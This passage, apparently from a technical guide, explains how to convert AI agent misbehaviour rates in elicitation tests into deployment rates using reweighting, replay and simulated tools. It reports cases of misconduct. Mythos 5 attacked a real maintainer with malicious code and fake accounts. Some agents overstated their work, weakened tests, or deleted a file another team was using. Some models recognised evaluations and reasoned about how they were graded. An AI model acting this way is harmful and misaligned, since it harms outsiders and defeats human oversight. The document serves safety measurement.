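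| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The hard-prompt rate is about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, no factor could convert the hard-prompt rate into the production rate, because the model failed none of the hard prompts but did misbehave in production. The factor also changes over time within a category. For hate, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5 but 120 for GPT-5.2.

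Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate curve for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

Each curve had two unknowns and only three past points to estimate them from (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2). Refitting the curves from the published rates gives an α of about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1 for sexual content, so in those categories a model that did worse on the test would get a lower forecast for real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models had failed between 7.7% and 16.3% of the hard prompts, so a score of zero was far outside the range of the data, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 16.

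This calibration method uses past releases to estimate how test scores relate to production rates. Design-based reweighting instead converts test scores to production rates using the known probabilities p(x) and q(x).

A conversion factor learned from one agent can fail for the next. In the company's tests, the raw failure rate of 10.3% is 147 times the weighted estimate of 0.07%. If a new version of the agent failed on 40% of blocked tasks with production access instead of 20%, with no other change, the raw rate would rise to 20.3%. Dividing by 147 would give 0.14%, but the weighted estimate would be only 0.09%. If the only change were instead a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3% in stratum 2 (work with write access to production data), the raw rate would rise only to 10.9%. That converts to 0.074%, but the weighted estimate would be 0.17%.

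Calibration still works for a hand-built suite whose q(x) nobody knows. It also corrects for test recognition if the effect is stable. If every agent fails half as often in tests as in deployment, the fitted curve will include that factor of two. But calibration requires an unchanged test, several past releases with known failure rates, and enough failures in each.

### Separating changes in traffic from faults in the test

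Replay errors have two sources. Users may behave differently after the release, and the test environment may differ from production. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The conversations |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in production | The environment |
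| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in production | Both |

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Using old conversations would not, by itself, have put any category off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used in production, a mismatch they have since fixed. Errors from the environment and from the old conversations can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the environment was realistic.

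The company can do the second comparison before releasing anything, by replaying its current agent on that agent's own logged sessions and checking whether the rates match those in the logs. If they don't, the test environment is at fault, and the same fault will probably distort the forecast for the next agent.

### Simulated tools

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next action depends on files, servers and other services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using the coding agent Codex.

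With enough background information, the simulator fooled a judge in 49.5% of pairs. That information included the original session, which records failures such as a brief service outage. This record is useful because, as the researchers note, unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The session is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one.

A score near 50% means that this judge could not find the differences. Both the judge and the simulator were based on GPT-5.4. Comparing simulated misbehaviour rates with known ones is a more direct check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own Codex sessions, the rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is encouraging, though the comparison covers only behaviours common enough to measure.

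Small faults in a simulator can greatly change the failure rate measured in a heavily tested stratum. Suppose the company's simulator tends to let a blocked command succeed on the second try. The agent would then seldom need to find another way round the block, so the 20% failure rate in stratum 3 would be too low. OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour from simulated Codex traffic.

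### How easily models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues also measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed a separate copy of the model a finished run and asked whether it came from production or from an evaluation. The model labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

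That result shows only what a model can work out when asked, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of what it was thinking during the test. In tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), the model explicitly said that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. It reasoned about how its work would be overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of the test runs, compared with 0.12% of production conversations.

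None of these figures measures how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour. An agent may recognise every test and still act as it would otherwise. But a tester who plans to convert an elicitation test into a deployment rate should probably assume that the agent can recognise the test, unless there is evidence to the contrary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a more convincing test environment, whose runs none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data.

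### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

A security incident in July 2026 shows how hard the effect is to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and the models could also reach the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs across all seven models tested. These rates come from a difficult hacking exercise with cyber safeguards switched off, so they are not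 deployment rates either.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. A questionnaire about what an agent would do is therefore a poor substitute for running the agent.

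They then wrote 100 similar scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for newer Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. It instead rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. If the newer models behave well partly because they recognise the test, a reweighted estimate will be too low, and the error could grow with each release even if the test and its weights stay the same.

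An estimate can be too high if a model attacks because it believes its target is simulated and no one will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret.

Discarding every run in which the model believes it is in a simulation would remove some failures that also occur in real use. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, so the mistaken belief was part of how the failure happened. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure that models voiced awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. It is better to report the rate with and without those runs and treat the difference as uncertainty in f(x).

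When Mythos 5 did not deliver an attack, the main explanation in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. If a simulator makes such steps harder than they really are, the measured failure rate will be too low.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers have no production logs to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent production data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

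In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish behaviours that occur once in a thousand turns from those that occur once in a million, but not to tell whether a rate has doubled.

Outsiders often cannot see a model's reasoning either. For the misalignment categories, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. Both results come from chat, and Williams and colleagues say agents would need separate validation.

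### What a natural sample of coding sessions can measure

The best public evidence on coding agents comes from sessions in which they work on real tasks with real tools. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of the research organisation Transluce used a language-model judge to look for two behaviours in about 8,600 such sessions. One was overselling, such as declaring an incomplete task finished. The other was monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens testing or review without the user's permission. The figures below count only severe cases, in which the misbehaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences.

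| Source of sessions | Monitor evasion | Overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Chat, the public collection | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own coding agents | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The headline rate of about 2% for each behaviour applies only to the public sessions. Pooling the two sources would give about 1.1%, but that figure depends on how many sessions came from each source, just as a raw test rate depends on how the tester divided the runs. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

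For a behaviour this common, a natural sample is precise enough without weighting. About 95 sessions showed the behaviour, so the 1.9% rate has a relative standard error of about 10%. The same sample would contain only three or four cases of data destruction at the company's rate of 0.07%. Natural sessions can therefore serve as a reference for the more common behaviours, while the elicitation test supplies most of the evidence about the rare one.

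To use the anchor, a tester applies the same judge to the elicitation test, reweights the results and compares the weighted rate with the natural rate. A test meant to represent SWE-Chat should give a weighted monitor-evasion rate of about 1.9%. If it gives 6%, the natural shares, the scenarios or the agent's behaviour in the test must not match deployment, and the tester should find out which before trusting estimates for rarer failures.

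### Freezing the forecast

A comparison is convincing only if nobody can adjust the forecast after seeing the result. Before looking at deployment data, the company should record its estimate and range, the period and traffic they apply to, the rule for sorting sessions into strata, the grader's exact prompt, and the scoring method.

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Both sets of forecasts were therefore made without seeing the outcomes, though some of the work came after the release. They also fixed the deployment period in advance, choosing the second and third weeks after release.

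Even so, they found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was in the hard-prompt forecasts, and the other was a transcription error that had made the previous-rate forecast look worse than it was. Both corrections made the replay look less impressive. They published the results from before and after the corrections, which lets readers see how much the conclusions changed. A company that corrects its forecast should also publish both versions.

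The company should then run the same grader on the new traffic, since a different one could create a false difference between the estimated and deployment rates or hide a real one. If the two rates agree, the grader may still be inaccurate, because the same false alarms could inflate both.

### Comparing a commoner event

With only about seven incidents of data destruction expected in 10,000 sessions, the company could learn more quickly, and with less harm to customers, from a milder event that often comes first. Suppose it counts sessions in which the agent looks for a credential nobody gave it, and finds the following in its original test:

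| Stratum | Natural share | Sessions with a credential search / runs | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine work | 94.9% | 10 / 200 | 4.7% |
| 2. Write access to production data | 5% | 30 / 300 | 0.5% |
| 3. Write access, and a blocked task | 0.1% | 300 / 500 | 0.06% |

The raw search rate is 34%, and the weighted estimate is 5.3%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The first 1,000 real sessions should therefore contain about 53 searches but only 0.7 cases of destroyed data. If the company finds 110 searches, it has good evidence that the forecast is wrong, probably before any data has been destroyed.

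Doubling the estimate for data destruction as well would be right only if the same cause affects both events equally. For example, the agent might look for credentials more often in real projects because those projects contain more credentials, yet be no more likely to delete anything.

A match is also limited evidence, because routine work accounts for nearly 90% of the credential searches. The failure rate in stratum 3 could be completely wrong without affecting the comparison. The company should check each stratum separately. It can use its sorting rule to find the roughly 100 sessions in 100,000 that belong to stratum 3, and grade only those. If the agent destroys data in 20% of them, as in the test, the count should be about 20, and it should fall between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. Finding only five would suggest that real blocks affect the agent differently from the simulated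 ones.

Deployment data can also reduce the uncertainty about routine work that left the upper limit on the deployment rate at 1.5%. If 10,000 randomly chosen real sessions contain seven incidents, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.13%.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When the forecast and the outcome differ, the company can separate the causes much as Williams and colleagues did. It first recalculates the estimate using the natural shares from the new traffic. Suppose strata 2 and 3 have both doubled, to 10% and 0.2% of sessions. With the failure rates from the test, the estimate rises from 0.07% to 0.14%. If the actual rate is also 0.14%, the change in traffic is enough to explain the difference.

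If the actual rate is 0.28%, it is still twice the estimate. Either the agent fails more often in use than in the test, or the sessions within each stratum have changed. To find out which, the company can replay some of the new sessions in its test environment. If the replay also gives 0.28%, the old test scenarios no longer represent real work. If it gives 0.14%, the test environment is the more likely cause.

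### Scoring the forecast

For rare events, a difference in percentage points hides most errors. A forecast of 0.01% and an actual rate of 0.1% are only 0.09 points apart, but customers would have ten times as many incidents as expected. Williams and colleagues therefore mostly report the multiplicative error:

multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast)

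The error factor is 1 for a perfect forecast and 2 for one that is half or twice the actual rate. This ratio is undefined if the observed rate is zero, so the rate for K events in N observations is adjusted to (K + ½) / (N + 1). If the company sees no incidents in its first 1,000 sessions, the adjusted rate is 0.05% and the weighted forecast is off by a factor of 1.4. If it sees 14 in 10,000, the adjusted rate is 0.145% and the weighted forecast is off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 71 for the raw test rate.

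Chance alone can produce a large error when events are few. If the true rate is exactly 0.07%, the expected count in 10,000 sessions is seven, but about 9% of the time the actual count will be at most half or at least twice that. The company should therefore report the count and an interval along with the factor. It should also say whether the forecast was too high or too low, because the formula treats both errors alike and an underestimate is usually more dangerous.

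For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used a different score, the average negative log-likelihood:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast, and lower scores are better. Forecasting the true rate gives the best score on average, so forecasters have no incentive to misreport their estimates. But common behaviours affect the overall score far more than rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the replay's score fell further behind the previous-rate forecast's on fabricated facts, where the replay was off by a factor of 2.5, than on calculator hacking, where it was off by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, the replay would have had the better overall score. A safety team that cares about rare, serious failures should report the multiplicative error for each behaviour and compare it with the error from assuming last period's rate.

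### Failures too rare for a plain replay

OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would probably miss. They suggest future versions could skew the sample to make failures more likely, then correct for the resulting bias. That would combine replay with the reweighting methods described earlier.

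Suppose a failure occurs in one in 10 million conversations, and only in a recognisable class that makes up 0.1% of all conversations. The failure rate within the class is then one in 10,000, so replaying 100,000 conversations from it should produce about ten failures. Multiplying the failure rate in the replays by 0.001 gives an estimate of the deployment rate. The logs would have to contain 100 million conversations to include 100,000 different ones from the class, and the estimate would miss any failures outside it. After release, the developer could check the estimate by grading new conversations from the same class.

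The work Williams and colleagues cite for this idea includes Wu and Hilton's study of rare outputs, the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, and *Estimating Tail Risks*. These three mainly concern single responses. Li and colleagues' study of unknown unknowns is closer to a test of agents because it weights whole coding sessions, but it estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. Neither that study nor the OpenAI replay compares a reweighted failure rate from an agent elicitation test with the rate after release.

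## Recording the sampling design so that others can check the rate

Most readers will never see deployment data, so they have to judge a reweighted rate by how the tester produced it. Two companies could both report 0.07%, even if one drew its scenarios at random and the other quietly dropped the runs that embarrassed it. To recompute or challenge the estimate, a reader needs ten things:

| Item | Why it matters | Can the tester reconstruct it later? |
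|---|---|---|
| Target population, unit and dates | A rate per session in September says little about a rate per tool call in March | Yes, but with hindsight it is tempting to pick a flattering target |
| Source of the natural shares, and their uncertainty | Doubling stratum 2's share adds 0.05 percentage points to the company's estimate | Yes, while the logs exist |
| How the tester generated, selected and discarded scenarios | A suite of scenarios kept because the agent failed them can show a 100% failure rate when the true one is 1% | Usually not |
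| Stratum or selection probability of every run | Nobody can calculate the weights without it | The stratum, yes; the probability, only if the sampling code survives |
| Runs and events per stratum | These show which few events the estimate depends on | Yes, from saved transcripts |
| Weights and any cap | A cap adds a bias that the standard error leaves out | Yes |
| Coverage, and the treatment of unmatched scenarios | Failures in sessions the test could not draw add nothing to the estimate | Partly |
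| Grader and its error rates | One false alarm in routine work raises the estimate from 0.07% to 0.54% | Yes, by regrading saved transcripts |
| Model version, tools and safeguards | Another version may fail at a different rate | Not if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model |
| Changes made after seeing results | Readers can judge whether someone steered the analysis | Rarely |

### What to save while sampling

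Records of rejected scenarios are the easiest to lose. Suppose the agent destroys data in one routine run, and an engineer blames the simulator and replaces the run. The engineer may be right, but replacing the run lowers the estimate from 0.54% to 0.07%, and the final data set shows 200 clean routine runs with no sign of the replacement.

The same applies to the stopping rule. If routine work fails 0.5% of the time, a batch of 200 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A team that runs up to three batches and reports the first one without failures has a 75% chance of finding such a batch.

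Even an honest stopping rule can change the estimate. Suppose the company had kept running stratum 2 (work with write access to production data) until it saw three failures, and the third came on run 300. Because the last run had to be a failure, the unbiased estimate of the stratum's failure rate is 2/299, not 3/300. The deployment estimate falls from 0.07% to 0.053%, although the transcripts are the same.

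The sampling program should log each scenario it draws before the agent acts, recording the scenario's identifier, stratum, selection probability and the time. Nobody should delete log entries, but they can mark an entry as discarded if they give a reason. Before the first run, the company should also save the stopping rule, the exact model version and the safeguard settings. If it deletes customer logs after a few months, it should keep the stratum counts and the code that produced them.

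### A completed record

The company's record might look like this, with some invented details added:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Target | All customer sessions with the coding agent in November 2026, counted per session |
| Event | The agent destroys data without authorisation, under a grading rule fixed before the test |
| Natural shares | A program sorted all 1,020,400 sessions from September 2026. Stratum 3's monthly share had ranged from 0.07% to 0.13% since March. |
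| Coverage | 20,400 sessions (2%) used tools on private networks, which the test environment lacks. The shares and the estimate describe the other 1,000,000. |
| Unmatched test scenarios | Engineers ran 12 blackmail scenarios separately. These have a weight of zero and are not among the 1,000 runs. |
| Selection | Random draws within each stratum, with one run per session |
| Discards | Nine draws (1, 2 and 6 in strata 1, 2 and 3), because the environment crashed before the agent acted. The program replaced each with another random draw from the same stratum. |
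| Stopping rule | 200, 300 and 500 completed runs, fixed in advance |
| Weights | 4.745, 0.167 and 0.002, with no cap |
| Grading | A language model flagged 1, 5 and 100 runs. People read all 500 transcripts in strata 1 and 2, removed three false alarms and found no missed failures. In stratum 3 they read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts and agreed with every verdict. |
| Agent | The release candidate of 1 October, with production instructions and safeguards, and simulated databases |
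| Changes after results | The first draft gave an upper limit of 0.12%. The company replaced it with 1.5% after a reviewer pointed out that it treated the zero in routine work as certain. |

One more table lets anyone recompute the rate without knowing about importance weights:

| Stratum | Logged sessions | Test runs | Logged sessions per run | Events | Sessions the events represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
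| 1. Routine work | 949,000 | 200 | 4,745 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Write access to production data | 50,000 | 300 | 167 | 3 | 500 |
| 3. Write access, and a blocked task | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | | 103 | 700 |

The estimate is 700 out of 1,000,000, or 0.07%. The table also shows that the estimate is weakest for routine sessions, where there were only 200 runs, each representing 4,745 sessions.

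### Stating the result

Few people will read the full record, so the short version has to hold up by itself. Four figures belong side by side:

| Raw test rate | Reweighted rate | Upper limit (one-sided 95%) | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% of runs | 0.07% of covered sessions | 1.5% of covered sessions | 2% of all sessions |

The accompanying statement could read:

> The agent destroyed data in 103 of 1,000 test runs. Half of the 1,000 runs came from a kind of session that makes up only 0.1% of covered use, so 10.3% overstates the failure rate customers should expect. Weighted to September's mix of sessions, the estimated rate is 0.07%, with an upper limit of 1.5%. The limit is high because the test included only 200 routine sessions. Neither figure covers the 2% of sessions that use tools on private networks. If the agent failed in all of those, the overall rate could be as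 high as 3.5%.

In the statement "In 1,000 realistic coding sessions, the agent destroyed data 10% of the time," the 10% depends on the mix of sessions, which is not realistic even though each session may well be.

A subtler mistake would be to write, "A stress test that provoked 103 failures puts the real rate at 0.07%, and at most 0.08%." The 0.07% estimate is correct, but the 0.08% limit is wrong because it was calculated as if all 103 failures were equally informative. The sentence also leaves out how few routine runs there were, and the untested 2%. This mistake is probably more dangerous than the first, because it looks like the work of someone who understands weighting.

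### What current reporting rules ask for

Survey researchers have detailed rules for disclosing how they sampled. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research to state whether they selected people from a known list with known, non-zero probabilities, which parts of the target population the list misses, and whether they oversampled anyone. They must also describe how they calculated the weights and where the population figures came from, or state that they used no weights. Within 30 days of a request, they must supply the unweighted size of each subgroup they report on and an account of what happened to the sampled cases, the survey equivalent of a discard log.

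Most of the code applies to AI tests, though it was not written for them. Its rule for samples without known selection probabilities is especially useful. Researchers may give a margin of error for such a sample only if they define that margin and explain the statistical model behind it. Otherwise they must say that they are giving none. A tester with a hand-written suite could follow the same rule and attach no margin of error to any claim about deployment.

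AAPOR asks whether the stated sampling error accounts for the design effect, the loss of precision due to weighting and clustering. By the usual formula, the company's design effect from weighting is about 4.5 (1,000 runs divided by the effective sample size of 222). Like the effective sample size, that figure is the same whichever event the company counts, so the company should instead report a standard error or limit for data destruction.

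The closest equivalent for AI evaluations is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist of 28 criteria covering benchmark tests of dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Under this checklist, developers should report the number of test items, how they chose any subset, and whether some items count more than others. They should also report the model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and whether they checked any automatic grader against people or another grader.

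None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers how common the test items are in real use. That is reasonable for a capability test, where one dangerous answer can be enough to show that the model has the capability. McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum score to be among the most informative results. But a company could meet every criterion and still leave readers unable to estimate a deployment rate from a test score. Agent testers would benefit from using the sampling items from the survey code together with the model and grader items from STREAM.

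Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. In early 2026, NIST sought comments on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

A second NIST document, AI 800-3 by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses regression models to quantify uncertainty and estimate each test item's difficulty. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent, and encourages evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. Accuracy on the wider set can be read as a deployment rate only if that set has the same mix of questions as real use.

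International guidance has a similar gap. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations but leaves out agent tests, red-teaming and the interpretation of results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state which contexts of use a test is meant to inform, which comes closer to specifying a target population.

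### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

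Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the test's score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. If that is a plain average, each scenario counts for 4% of the score, whether agents meet it every day or once a year. The tracker describes the test as measuring "how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks", which sounds like a deployment rate, but its front page gives no figures for how often each scenario occurs in deployment.

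The score still somewhat limits what the deployment rate could be. GPT-6.2 Astra's mean of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means that its cheating rates add up to 20%, so it might have cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. If sessions like that scenario make up a tenth of a company's use, and the agent never cheats in the rest, the deployment rate is 2%. If they make up one session in 10,000, it is 0.002%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score allows any deployment rate from 0% to 100%, because the model could never cheat in as many as nine scenarios and always cheat in as many as 15.

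The large gap between these two models is still good evidence about which one cheats more on tasks like Gray Swan's, since both faced the same scenarios. Small gaps are weaker evidence. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and a different mix of the same scenarios could easily put it ahead of Astra. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Five clean runs are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 45% for that variant, so an estimate from a few variants would be imprecise even for someone who knew the natural frequencies.

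Press coverage has already made the meaning of the score unclear. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios", which is impossible because the test has 25 scenarios and each one counts for 4%. The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) describes the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as "far less likely to cheat while carrying out complex tasks" but doesn't mention the test's mix of scenarios.

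Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts, but others could still reweight the results with a one-line description of each scenario and its number of runs and cheating cases. A company could count similar sessions in its own logs, such as those in which customers ask an agent to clear a shared cache, and use those counts to set its own weights.

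### When the logs are confidential

A company can usually publish the counts of runs and events in each stratum, since they reveal nothing about customers' code. The natural shares may be more sensitive if they show how customers use the product. Publishing the weights instead doesn't protect the shares, because anyone can recover a stratum's share by multiplying its weight by its fraction of the test runs.

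Rounding the shares works if the company rounds to significant figures. Rounding to whole percentages would turn them into 95%, 5% and 0%, which removes stratum 3 and lowers the estimate to 0.05%. If the company instead publishes only ranges, such as 4% to 6% of covered sessions for stratum 2 and 0.05% to 0.2% for stratum 3, a reader can still calculate that the estimate is between 0.05% and 0.10%.

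If a stratum is so small that it might identify a single customer, the company could publish one combined contribution for strata 2 and 3, 0.07 percentage points, with its standard error. It should not pool the two strata's runs and events, because doing so badly biases the estimate.

Some details have to stay private. For tests of biological risks, Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes that developers publish the analysis method, main findings and limitations, share detailed methods within trusted networks, and disclose non-public datasets only in private. By analogy, the company would publish its sampling design and keep its customer sessions private. STREAM gives developers credit for an omitted detail if they have shown it to an independent party and the report includes that party's statement.

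Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a closer form of access. The company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The evaluators share evidence and reasoned conclusions in place of the unpublished material. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

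An auditor checking a reweighted rate should start where an error would change the estimate most. For the coding company, the auditor should sort a fresh random sample of logged sessions into strata, compare the draw log with the reported runs to find missing batches, and read all 200 routine transcripts. The auditor can leave the last 400 transcripts in stratum 3 for later, because a mistake in one of them would barely change the estimate.
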